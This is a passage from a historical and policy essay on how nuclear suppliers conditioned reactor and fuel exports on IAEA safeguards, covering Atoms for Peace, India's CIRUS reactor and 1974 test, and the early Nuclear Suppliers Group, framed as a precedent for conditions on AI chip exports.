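# Nuclear supply conditioned on IAEA safeguards as a precedent for governed AI chip exports

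## How nuclear suppliers trade access for inspection

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting, monitoring and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. Since the 1950s, governments that sell reactors, fuel and nuclear know-how have asked buyers to accept such checks in return. In this access-for-verification bargain, the buyer gets a controlled technology and lets someone check how it is used. A condition of supply is anything the buyer must agree to before the supplier will export. Since 2024 the United States has attached, or tried to attach, similar conditions to exports of AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, and the nuclear bargains are the obvious precedent.

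### Why a civil programme can serve a weapons programme

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, which neutrons of any energy can split. A uranium bomb needs a large amount of uranium-235 in concentrated form, and enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to only a few per cent, but a plant that can do this can also enrich it much further if the operator rearranges the machines or feeds the product through again. The IAEA safeguards glossary sets the boundary between low enriched uranium and high enriched uranium (HEU) at 20% uranium-235. A state could use HEU in an explosive without the further enrichment that low enriched uranium would need.

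Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. When a uranium-238 nucleus in a reactor captures a neutron, it becomes plutonium-239 after two radioactive decays. Uranium-fuelled reactors therefore make plutonium whenever they run. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with fission products whose intense radiation makes the fuel very hard to handle, until someone separates it chemically, a process called reprocessing.

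Running a reactor brings a state less close to a bomb than owning an enrichment or reprocessing plant does. A state that imports its fuel and cannot reprocess it has plutonium it cannot readily extract and uranium too dilute for a weapon. A state with either kind of plant can make weapons material, and only its own choices about how long to run the machines and where to send the product separate civil from military use. A reactor still helps a would-be bomb-maker indirectly, because running one trains engineers and gives a respectable reason for buying specialised equipment.

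To quantify the danger, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material with which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This amount allows for losses in manufacture, so it differs from a critical mass. "Conversion time" is the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a weapon, assuming that the necessary facilities exist, engineers have tested the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready.

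| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| HEU metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or HEU in pure compounds such as oxide | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 8 kg or 25 kg, as above | 1–3 months |
| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 t of natural or 20 t of depleted uranium) | 3–12 months |

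On these figures, reprocessing cuts the time a state would need to make weapon components from months to weeks. The conversion times also govern how quickly the IAEA aims to detect a loss, so inspectors need to visit a store of separated plutonium more often than a stock of fresh power-reactor fuel.

### Treaty, inspector and supplier

Three sets of actors keep the bargain going, and it is easy to credit one with the powers of another.

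The legal duty comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under Article III.1, every party other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) accepts IAEA safeguards on its peaceful nuclear activities. Under Article III.2, exporters may not supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing, using or producing it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material in question is under safeguards. This rule does not require safeguards on all the nuclear material in the recipient country, a condition suppliers did not agree to demand until 1992. The treaty also offers a benefit in Article IV, which affirms the parties' right to peaceful nuclear energy and to cooperation in developing it.

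The IAEA carries out inspections but doesn't license exports or take part in the work of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the informal group of 48 exporting governments that sets common export guidelines. After a breach, its powers are mostly limited to reporting. *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the IAEA's model text for NPT states, allows the agency's Board of Governors to call on a state to take urgent action "without delay". If the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, the Board may use the measures in the IAEA's statute, which include reporting to the UN Security Council.

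Supplier governments decide whether anything ships. They usually write their terms into a bilateral cooperation agreement with the buyer. Some agreements made before IAEA safeguards were operating gave the supplier the job of inspecting, and the parties later asked the IAEA to take over. Suppliers can also impose commercial penalties. Under the NSG's guidelines, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013), suppliers that suspect a violation should consult promptly, consider suspending transfers while they do so, and then agree on a response that "could include the termination of nuclear transfers".

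The IAEA can find a breach but cannot cut off the fuel. The supplier governments can, but they must first agree among themselves that the evidence is good enough. Much of what went wrong in later cases happened between the IAEA's finding and the suppliers' decision.

### Three levels of safeguards

IAEA safeguards have three levels of scope. Specialists often refer to each level by the number of the Information Circular (INFCIRC) in which the IAEA published the model text.

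Item-specific safeguards, under INFCIRC/66, are the narrowest and oldest type. The IAEA's first rules, issued in 1961, covered only reactors with less than 100 megawatts of thermal output. The 1965 system extended to reactors of every size, and the Board added reprocessing plants in 1966 and conversion and fuel fabrication plants in 1968. Each agreement lists specific items (a reactor, a batch of fuel, a quantity of heavy water) and forbids the state to use them for any military purpose. The state supplies design information on its principal facilities and accounts for the listed items. Plutonium produced in a listed reactor is also covered, as an IAEA paper to its General Conference explains. Inspectors go where the listed items are. The rules on inspectors' notice and access come from a separate 1961 IAEA document, which binds a state only to the extent that its own agreement incorporates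 it.

These safeguards don't cover what the state builds for itself and runs on its own uranium. A buyer can therefore keep every promise about an imported reactor while its own engineers, some of them trained on that reactor, run an uninspected plant. Only India, Israel and Pakistan now have safeguards of this type. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the IAEA concluded that the safeguarded items in all three had remained in peaceful use that year. All three states have nuclear weapons, though Israel has never confirmed its own, so that conclusion is true but gives very little information about their nuclear programmes as a whole.

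Comprehensive safeguards, which older texts call "full-scope", follow INFCIRC/153, and they are what Article III requires of NPT members without nuclear weapons. They reach all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful activities, wherever it came from. The state owes the IAEA:

- an initial report on all its nuclear material, within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement enters into force
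- a report on every change in inventory, within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happens
- a material balance report within 30 days of each physical stocktaking
- design information on each facility, which under a 1992 revision falls due as soon as the state decides to build (before that, 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant was early enough).

Mining and ore processing are exempt. The accounting duties begin when uranium becomes pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich.

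Inspectors' right of entry is much narrower than the state's duty to declare. While checking the initial report, they may visit any location where that report or their own inspections indicate nuclear material. After that, routine inspections give access only to accounting records and agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities. The IAEA normally gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, including at reactors. It may make some routine visits unannounced. The text also caps inspection effort, with a maximum of 50 inspector-days a year for a reactor (a sixth of a "man-year" of 300 inspector-days). A state can object to individual inspectors and can send officials to accompany the rest.

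To go beyond this, the IAEA may seek a special inspection when its information is inadequate. But it must first consult the state, and it gains access to additional places "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the matter goes to the Board. So although the IAEA has a formal right to seek access to an undeclared building that an inspector finds suspicious, in practice the request becomes a diplomatic dispute.

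Comprehensive agreements have two further gaps. First, a state may withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, such as submarine propulsion, whereas item-specific agreements rule out every military purpose. Second, states with very little nuclear material can sign a "small quantities protocol", which suspends most safeguards procedures. The original version exempted them from all inspections, which the Board acknowledged in 2005 was a weakness.

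The Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540) dates from May 1997, after Iraq had run a secret programme alongside inspected facilities. It supplements a state's existing safeguards agreement. According to an IAEA account of the reform, the protocol's main aim is to provide assurance about "both declared and possible undeclared activities". It expands the state's declaration from an account of nuclear material to a description of its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including research, and its exports of specified equipment. The US Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that the declaration also covers approved plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

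Additional protocols also widen inspectors' access. As the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains, the IAEA can ask to enter "[a]ny location specified by the Agency", on at least 24 hours' notice, to rule out undeclared activity or settle a question about the state's declaration. For certain inspections at declared nuclear facilities, the notice falls to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. Inspectors may take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment or reprocessing missing from the state's records. The IAEA calls these visits complementary access and has published a practical guide to how states can prepare for them (IAEA 2014). A state may insist on "managed access", which places limits on the visit to protect commercial or security secrets without preventing the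 check.

Only a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must accept every measure in the Additional Protocol if it adopts one. A state with an item-specific agreement chooses which measures to accept, so two countries with Additional Protocols can have quite different obligations.

When a state has only comprehensive safeguards, the IAEA can conclude that its *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has the protocol in force, the IAEA can conclude, after reviewing the state as a whole, that *all* its nuclear material did. In the early 2020s, according to the Japanese disarmament website Hiroshima for Peace, 72 states had received the wider conclusion, the IAEA was still evaluating 60 others, and 45 had comprehensive safeguards but no protocol in force.

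### Counting the material

Safeguards agreements of any scope depend on bookkeeping. The IAEA treats material accounting, which resembles a warehouse stocktake, as the fundamental measure and uses seals and cameras to supplement it.

1. The IAEA divides each plant into "material balance areas", zones small enough for the operator to measure whatever enters or leaves.
2. The operator records every receipt and shipment, batch by batch. Opening inventory plus receipts minus shipments gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be there.
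3. At intervals the operator takes a physical inventory, measuring what actually is there.
4. Inspectors check both figures independently. They count and weigh, read the records against each other, take samples for laboratory analysis, and measure radiation from sealed items.
5. The difference between the book inventory and the physical inventory is the material unaccounted for (MUF).

In symbols:

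MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

where PB is the beginning physical inventory, X the sum of increases, Y the sum of decreases and PE the ending physical inventory. Suppose a plant opens the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg, ships 480 kg and finds 118 kg at the close. The books call for 120 kg. The MUF is 2 kg, a quarter of a significant quantity.

Whether 2 kg of material unaccounted for (MUF) is alarming depends on the type of plant. Most reactors are "item facilities", where the material stays in whole, numbered fuel assemblies. Their MUF should be zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. To hide a missing assembly, someone has to substitute a dummy or borrow a real one from another site during the inspection, and the IAEA lists both methods. Enrichment and reprocessing plants are "bulk facilities", which handle gas, liquid and powder. A nonzero MUF is normal there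 because some material clings to pipes and filters and every measurement has some error.

A normal MUF can be large enough to hide a diversion. The IAEA expects the uncertainty in closing a material balance, expressed as one standard deviation, to be 0.2% for uranium enrichment and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so measurement error alone could hide enough plutonium for about ten bombs.

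A theft must be larger still before inspectors can detect it with confidence. If errors follow a normal distribution and inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty, they must set their alarm at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. A loss of that size would trip the alarm only half the time. To give inspectors a 95% chance of detection, the loss would have to reach roughly 263 kg, about 33 significant quantities. Monthly balances help against a single large removal, since 1% of a month's throughput is under 7 kg. They help much less against a state that takes a little each month, because an instrument that reads slightly wrong in January will probably read wrong in the same direction in December.

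Inspectors can count the fuel at a reactor, but at a large reprocessing plant they have to estimate the amount of nuclear material, and their error is larger than the amount needed for a bomb. This explains why suppliers will sell a reactor under terms on which they would never sell a reprocessing plant. A large reprocessing plant can still be inspected, and seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design exist partly to cover what the estimates miss.

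### The interest in AI chips, and five questions for every case

The most advanced AI systems need thousands of specialised chips, which are physical objects with ordinary commercial uses, and a supplier could in principle track them and check how they are used. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines the nuclear record for lessons about such checks. It finds that both fields require rules for companies as well as governments, protection for secrets during inspections, and a national count of dual-use items. It also reports no known major failure of the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards when combined with the Additional Protocol, whereas comprehensive safeguards alone repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. That clean record is limited evidence, because Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious violations, and an undiscovered failure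 would not appear in it. He concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying chips would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed, though he thinks states are for now less willing to accept the burden of verification. Baker was writing about treaties between states, whereas the current American approach works through sales and aims at what could be called governed chips, which are sold with technical or legal means of checking where they are or how they are used. A seller's power to insist on such terms depends on what the buyer could get elsewhere, which cannot be determined from a study of inspection methods.

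Five questions bring out the terms of a bargain of this kind, whether the goods are reactors or chips.

1. *What was the buyer offered?* It may be a whole reactor, or fuel for one, or only a promise of future supply. The more the buyer wants it, the more it will concede.
2. *What access did it have to give?* For nuclear buyers the answer is usually one of the three levels above, sometimes with extra promises, such as a pledge not to enrich or reprocess.
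3. *Where else could it buy?* This is the buyer's outside option, and it includes making the technology at home. A condition that one supplier imposes and another waives mostly moves the sale.
4. *What could inspectors see?* Legal rights of entry are half of the answer. The other half is technical, as the 80 kg of uncertain plutonium shows, and a bargain can be strong on one and weak on the other.
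5. *What followed a breach?* Someone had to notice it and someone had to act, and in the nuclear system those have rarely been the same people. The buyer, meanwhile, usually still had the reactor.

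## Atoms for Peace and India's CIRUS reactor, 1953–1974

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the leading nuclear governments start contributing uranium and fissile material from their own stockpiles to a new international agency, according to the text of the speech published by the Nuclear Museum. Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* recounts that the agency would impound, store and protect the material and apply it to agriculture, medicine and other peaceful work. The American programme of nuclear assistance that followed became known as Atoms for Peace.

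Eisenhower had in effect proposed a bank for fissile material. States that had the material would contribute it, states without it would borrow, and the bank would monitor its use. Borrowers would have had no other supplier, so the bank could have refused further loans to any state that cheated. By the time the IAEA opened in 1957, the United States was already dealing with buyers directly, and very little material ever passed through the agency.

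### The American agreements

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed direct nuclear deals between the United States and other countries. Section 123 requires an agreement with the buyer's government before any significant nuclear export, hence the name "123 agreement". Turkey signed the first one for research reactors in June 1955. That month, Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of a research reactor for friendly countries. The standard agreement let the buyer lease up to 6 kg of uranium-235, in uranium enriched to at most 20%. That is less than a tenth of a significant quantity. By the autumn of 1956 the United States had negotiated agreements with 39 nations, though some never led to a reactor.

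In return, the agreements generally gave American officials access to operating records and any place they needed to visit to check compliance. Many buyers found this easier to accept than international inspection. An IAEA history of the period suggests that visits by friendly Americans might have been tolerable, but that many governments, not only newly independent ones, were outraged by the idea of visits from unknown foreigners, "including possibly enemy aliens".

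The United States was also competing with other suppliers. In January 1955 the Soviet Union announced that it would help China and four East European allies with research reactors, and Britain, France and Canada all had nuclear industries that could export. Officials from Australia, Canada, South Africa, Britain and the United States met in London from 26 February to 3 March 1959 to discuss how this competition would affect safeguards. Their agreed summary, *Five-Power Discussions* (1959), called for a common standard among all suppliers, "at least of the Western world". Without one, countries that insisted on inspection would lose business and influence to countries that did not, and each of the five reserved the right to reconsider applying safeguards to its own exports. They wanted inspection "to buy time" until East and West could agree on something wider, though they did not expect it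 to be foolproof.

### The Statute, Euratom and India's objections

The inspection system that these suppliers hoped to share hardly existed yet. Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, which governments adopted in October 1956, gave the agency wide inspection rights, but only over projects that it assisted or that the parties asked it to monitor.

Some negotiators proposed that states deposit fissile material with the IAEA and withdraw it only under safeguards. Homi Bhabha, the physicist who led India's nuclear programme, helped defeat the proposal. Under the final text, the agency can require states to deposit only the material they don't need for peaceful research and reactors.

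Two years later the United States made an exception to its own rules. In 1958 it agreed to a joint power-reactor programme with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), a group of six West European countries, that left inspection to Euratom's own staff. Critics immediately objected to this right of self-inspection, according to a case study by ODI, a London development think tank. The bitterest opponent was Sterling Cole, an American and the IAEA's first director general. He argued that the concession undermined the agency's core task and that other regions would soon demand the same, starting with a "Latinatom". He lost, mainly because Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were deeply committed to European integration. Reactor makers also put pressure on Eisenhower. In April 1958 the president of Westinghouse complained to him that Britain was subsidising its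 reactors and that Westinghouse would need a subsidy to compete in Europe.

Euratom's "self-inspection" was stricter than the name suggests, because West Germans and Italians also had a say in the body that oversaw French plants. But it made one of India's complaints harder to answer. In a 1960 aide-mémoire, forwarded by the US embassy in New Delhi (State Department, 1960), the Indian government argued that the IAEA's proposed system would apply only to countries that needed the agency's help, meaning the less industrialised ones. Countries that had just thrown off colonial rule feared losing their independence again if outsiders controlled their power production. India said it would accept controls that applied to every nation, including the great powers.

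India also disputed which items safeguards should cover. The government argued that reactors and uranium ore were ordinary goods, and that importing a reactor would not by itself enable a country to make a bomb. The country would also need a continuous supply of nuclear material, and if it was advanced enough to provide that, it could build its own reactor. Onerous terms on uranium, the government said, would only lead buyers to develop their own deposits at a higher cost. India was prepared, for the time being, to accept safeguards on "special" fissile material such as enriched uranium, but its representative in the IAEA working group opposed applying them to equipment or non-nuclear material.

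This argument has considerable merit. Canadian officials had themselves reported in 1958 that safeguards were pushing some countries towards expensive production of their own. But the exemptions India requested would have freed from safeguards an imported reactor that used imported heavy water and domestically mined uranium, and India was about to start up such a reactor at Trombay, near Bombay.

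The IAEA's 23-member Board provisionally approved the first safeguards rules in the spring of 1960. According to the State Department's *Background on IAEA Safeguards Document* (1960), sixteen members voted in favour and none against. Three Soviet-bloc members, India and Ceylon abstained, and two others took no part. Brazil, Mexico, Peru and the Philippines voted in favour, so not every likely buyer shared India's view. The rules exempted reactors below 3 megawatts, up to a total of 6 megawatts per country, although the Americans had wanted at least nominal checks on all of these reactors.

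The agency had been slow to adopt rules and to hire inspectors. It hired its first inspectors two years after its founding and carried out its first inspection in 1962, according to *Inspectors for Peace*, the Arms Control Association's review of Elisabeth Roehrlich's history of the IAEA. By then Moscow was dropping its opposition to safeguards. The Board approved the broader 1965 system without dissent, Willrich records.

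### Canada's reactor and its terms

Canada and India signed their reactor agreement on 28 April 1956, six months before governments adopted the IAEA's Statute. Canada offered a version of its NRX research reactor as aid under the Colombo Plan, a development scheme that began in the Commonwealth. According to the summary in *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), Canada would pay the external costs of design, manufacture and supervision, and would train the staff. India would provide the site, local labour and materials. The agreement limited the reactor to peaceful purposes but gave Canada no right to inspect it.

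NRX ran on natural uranium, which cannot sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water because the water absorbs too many neutrons. Heavy water, in which the hydrogen is the heavier isotope deuterium, absorbs far fewer. With a supply of heavy water, India could fuel the reactor from its own uranium, without an enrichment plant or a foreign fuel supplier. Such a reactor is also a good source of plutonium. *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports*, a September 1958 paper by the Canadian Mission to the IAEA, put NRX's plutonium output at 9 kg a year, just over one significant quantity.

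According to the historian Robert Anderson's *Slow Release*, which draws on Canadian and US archives, Canada had already committed its own heavy water, so it quietly asked the United States, which supplied almost twenty tonnes. The reactor, first called CIR, became CIRUS. It started up in 1960 and reached full power in 1963. India promised Washington, too, that it would use the heavy water for research into, and use of, atomic energy for peaceful purposes.

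The 1956 agreement had left the supply of fuel for later, which gave Canada a second chance to ask for inspection. It used the chance badly. On 6 February 1960 the Canadian high commissioner wrote to Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru with terms that both governments meant to keep secret. A Canadian diplomat, Harry Williamson, showed the letter to American officials that April without letting them keep a copy, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) summarises it:

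- Canada would supply up to 100 fuel elements, and India could use its own fuel as well.
- India would use the Canadian material, and any plutonium made from it, only for peaceful purposes.
- India's Atomic Energy Commission would keep the records, inspect itself and count the fuel once a year.
- Canada could request a joint audit, but the two sides would write the report together.
- The audit would cover only plutonium from Canadian fuel, which nobody could tell apart from plutonium made in Indian fuel. India could choose instead to put an equivalent amount at Canada's disposal, at a fair market price.

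The American responded that "the Canadians had no safeguards". Williamson did not really disagree. Speaking off the record, he explained that Bhabha had negotiated the terms with Lorne Gray, the president of the state company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, before Canada's foreign ministry knew of them. He said Canada also had reason to accept the terms because the Indians would otherwise have finished the reactor alone and filled it with Indian fuel, and a failure at start-up would have damaged Canada's reputation.

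Canada had thus lost its bargaining power by building first and negotiating afterwards. Its own 1958 paper had advised refusing supplies to any country whose good faith was in serious doubt. The paper had also recommended regular audits with spot checks by visiting inspectors, though it estimated that even these might miss a diversion of 5–10%. That margin hardly mattered at CIRUS, because India could lawfully keep all the plutonium and Canada had only India's word about how it would be used.

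### What outsiders could see, and the test of May 1974

India began building a reprocessing plant at Trombay in 1961, and in 1964 it separated the first plutonium from CIRUS fuel there. American scientists had openly described the chemical process at a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955. No foreign supplier had inspection rights at the plant.

In 1964 American analysts noted that India was changing the reactor's fuel as often as every six months, according to a declassified US document reported by IBTimes UK. A short spell in the reactor leaves less plutonium-240, an isotope that complicates bomb design, so the frequent changes were suspicious but proved nothing. The analysts judged that India could by then begin developing weapons if it chose to. By 1968 Canada too had found signs that India might be working on an explosive device, which left it "unsettled", according to the National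 Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records.

The suppliers knew of the risk, but they and India had not agreed on what India's promise of peaceful use meant. The United States, like several other countries, had promoted "peaceful nuclear explosions" for digging canals and harbours, and India maintained that a device for such purposes would be a peaceful use. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* recounts that Washington rejected this in a formal note in November 1970, saying it would regard explosives made with plutonium from US-assisted reactors as incompatible with the cooperation agreements. Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide freedom to use the technology for any peaceful purpose. The note came fourteen years after the heavy-water pledge, and India had never agreed to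 the American interpretation.

Access to Indian officials was a poor substitute for inspection. Lorne Gray, who had settled the fuel terms with Bhabha, visited India in early 1972 and came back reassured. The US Embassy in Canada's cable *India's Nuclear Intentions* (1972) reported his view that there was "no chance" of a test while Indira Gandhi was prime minister and Homi Sethna chaired the Atomic Energy Commission. Anderson dates the secret decision to test to 1971–72, around the time of Gray's visit.

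On 18 May 1974 India exploded a fission device under the Rajasthan desert, using at most about 8 kg of plutonium. The Canadians estimated that CIRUS could make that much in a year. Two IAEA inspectors were in India at the time, but they had no right to inspect CIRUS. One of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of the explosion from the front pages of the newspapers, according to Reyes (2024), in *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*.

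In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent that day to the US embassy in London, the American official Schneider (1974) set out the US position. If the plutonium had come from CIRUS, as he assumed, the United States had "a problem" with the Indian government, which did not share the US reading of the 1956 pledge. He also reviewed India's public statements about nuclear explosives and concluded, "We find no dissimulation here." The suppliers had no agreed ruling on whether India had broken its word and no way to take back the plutonium. They could refuse to sell India anything more, which Canada did at once, and they could tighten the terms for other buyers, which led to the NSG.

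### Did the programme spread the bomb or buy inspection?

CIRUS is the best evidence for the claim that Atoms for Peace spread the means of making weapons. In *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls*, Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko find that diverted peaceful supplies played "a prominent role" in the known cases of proliferation, all of which they class as failures of export control. According to Reyes, Roehrlich also accepts that states which received technical assistance were more likely to pursue weapons, a claim based on cross-country statistics.

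It is harder to say how much the imports gave India. The aide-mémoire's claim that a capable country would build its own reactor was credible, and Williamson worried in 1960 that the Indians would carry on without Canada. But the Dhruva reactor, India's own successor to CIRUS, did not start up until 1985. Canada and the United States probably saved India years, and the trained staff may have been as valuable as the reactor.

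The charge fits the wider American programme less well. Canada gave India the CIRUS reactor, and the United States supplied its heavy water on weaker terms than those of a normal US research agreement. Those agreements lent small amounts of low-enriched fuel and gave the United States the right to inspect. If every supplier had kept to that model, India would have had to accept inspection of CIRUS or find both a reactor and heavy water elsewhere.

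The programme's defenders can reply that without the offer of technology there would have been few states to inspect. Roehrlich's research supports them. In Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024), *Roundtable Review 15-24*, a set of scholarly reviews of Roehrlich's book, Melina Antonia Buns recounts its argument that technical assistance was the IAEA's "selling point" and the main reason states joined. Broad membership then gave safeguards a broad reach. On Roehrlich's account, however, the IAEA became a central arena for non-proliferation only after the NPT gave it the job of verification in 1968, when the reactors of the 1950s had long been running. Atoms for Peace built up the institution that later suppliers would use, but it didn't secure inspection in return for the early exports that most needed it.

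Later sales to India suggest that firmer terms might have been available. In July 1960 Viscount Hood, a British diplomat, raised concerns at the State Department about India's search for power reactors. A second State Department *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960) records that Nehru had rejected Prime Minister Harold Macmillan's personal appeal to accept safeguards. The Soviet Union had publicly offered India a reactor without them, France would not commit itself, and British manufacturers wanted to compete. Hood asked whether insisting on safeguards was worth the risk of losing the Indian market to the Soviet Union, but the Americans continued to insist on them.

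India then bought its first power reactors, at Tarapur, from the United States under a 1963 agreement, and accepted safeguards on them. It also accepted safeguards on the Rajasthan power station, which Canada helped to build. Under *INFCIRC/211*, in force from 30 September 1971, the IAEA took over inspection of the Canadian deal and applied safeguards in both Canada and India. Hood had raised a similar reciprocal arrangement in 1960, but he and the Americans had thought India unlikely to accept it.

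## The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the demand for comprehensive safeguards, 1974–1992

The plutonium for India's May 1974 test came from CIRUS, a reactor that no outsider could inspect. Item-specific safeguards on CIRUS would have closed that route, but India could still have built another reactor itself and kept inspectors out. The suppliers therefore had to decide how to ensure that every nuclear export carried safeguards, and whether to sell at all to a state that kept part of its programme closed to inspectors. They had agreed on export safeguards by 1978, but did not adopt a common rule against selling to states with partly closed programmes until 1992.

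### The trigger list and the London guidelines

Some exporters had begun work before the test. The NPT's rule on exports covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use, but the treaty doesn't define the phrase. An exporter that read it strictly could lose a sale to one that read it loosely. From 1971 fifteen governments met in Vienna under Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, to agree on a reading. By August 1974, as Anthony and colleagues recount, they had produced two memoranda, one on nuclear material and one on equipment such as reactors and reprocessing plants. The equipment memorandum became known as the trigger list, because exporting anything on it triggered IAEA safeguards. Strulak (1993), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*, sets out what members would demand from non-nuclear-weapon states outside the NPT:

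- a promise not to use the goods for a nuclear explosion, which left no room for India's "peaceful" kind
- IAEA safeguards on the goods and on nuclear material made with them
- the same terms from any third country that later acquired the goods.

These safeguards were still item-specific. The committee also lacked France, a major exporter that had refused to join the NPT and would not take part in a body set up to interpret it.

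Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and his planning staff discussed a wider meeting of suppliers on 31 July 1974. Stewart (2025), in *Finally a functional regime*, reconstructs the talks from British archives. The United States invited Britain, the Soviet Union, West Germany, France, Canada and Japan, and the seven began meeting in London in 1975. None objected to safeguards on exports, but they disagreed over whether a buyer should have to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, as Canada, Britain and the United States wanted. Before the third meeting, in September 1975, British officials counted four of the seven in favour and two more that would agree if France did.

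France refused to make comprehensive safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Its officials regarded any link between exports and the NPT as discriminatory, and they did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western committee that restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. The British proposed an alternative they called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would itself come under safeguards. The Americans doubted that this would work, but they hoped France might dislike it enough to accept comprehensive safeguards as a condition for sensitive exports only. In November 1975 France accepted a set of guidelines that did not address comprehensive safeguards.

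The IAEA published the guidelines in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254, on behalf of the suppliers, by then fifteen governments. Unlike the Zangger memoranda, the guidelines also covered sales to NPT members. They required physical protection of nuclear material, and the supplier's permission before a buyer used a supplied enrichment plant to enrich uranium above 20%. The suppliers promised only "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants.

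After a full meeting in September 1977, the group did not meet again until March 1991. Strulak, the Polish diplomat who chaired the 1992 meeting, blames the commercial interests of suppliers who did not want stricter terms. Stewart puts more weight on French doctrine and on President Jimmy Carter's decision to concentrate on reprocessing. Carter's officials moved the argument into an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, and one of them, Joseph Nye, later told Stewart that this had kicked comprehensive safeguards "into the long grass". Strulak's explanation fits West Germany and Switzerland better, since neither shared France's objection to the NPT and both later sold to a buyer that refused comprehensive safeguards.

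Pakistan's purchases showed another drawback of the suppliers not meeting. France told Pakistan in March 1977 that it was cancelling the sale of a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan was already buying parts in Europe for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. British officials had learned in 1976 that Pakistan might be looking for inverters, which regulate the electricity supply to motors and have many ordinary uses. The trigger list did not cover such dual-use goods. In 1978 Britain approached five governments whose companies made inverters and six more whose companies might. It was wary of approaching the Soviet Union because it feared Moscow would use the issue to draw Pakistan closer. Pakistan had working centrifuges by the end of that year.

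### The American law of 1978

In March 1978 Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made comprehensive safeguards a condition of significant American nuclear exports to any non-nuclear-weapon state. Existing customers had a grace period of up to two years. The president could waive the condition, but Congress could overrule him. The law also gave the United States a say in what buyers later did with American technology. *Memorandum from the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* (1979) gives the example of a transfer of heavy-water technology, for which the Act would have required the United States to obtain a right of consent over the reprocessing of any fuel irradiated with the resulting heavy water.

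Other suppliers adopted the condition at different times. Strulak dates Canada's decision to 1976, Australia's and Sweden's to 1977, and Poland's and Czechoslovakia's to 1978, but Japan's only to 1989 and Germany's to 1990. For a dozen years, a buyer that refused comprehensive safeguards lost access to American and Canadian reactors but could still buy from West Germany, France or Switzerland. The suppliers' 1978 guidelines allowed those sales.

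### Buyers and their alternatives

The effect of the stricter terms depended largely on what each buyer could get without accepting them. The table lists these alternatives and what inspectors could see by the mid-1980s.

| Buyer | Alternative to the stricter terms | Open to inspectors | Closed to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A French reprocessing plant, at the risk of US support | All declared nuclear material | Nothing declared |
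| Taiwan | Almost none | All declared nuclear material | Nothing declared |
| Argentina | West German and Swiss suppliers, and its own engineers | Imported reactors and heavy-water plant | Enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu |
| Brazil | West Germany, and its own armed forces' laboratories | American and West German plants | The navy's centrifuges |
| India | France for fuel, and its own reactors | Tarapur and Rajasthan | CIRUS and Dhruva |
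| South Africa | European fuel dealers, and its own enrichment plant | Safari-1 research reactor and Koeberg power station | The plant that made uranium for bombs |

South Korea wanted to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from France. President Park Chung-hee had authorised work towards a weapons option in late 1974, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. South Korea joined the NPT in 1975, so the IAEA would have inspected the plant. Washington was still worried, and Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, warned Kissinger that the plant could produce enough plutonium for several bombs a year if Seoul ever renounced its obligations.

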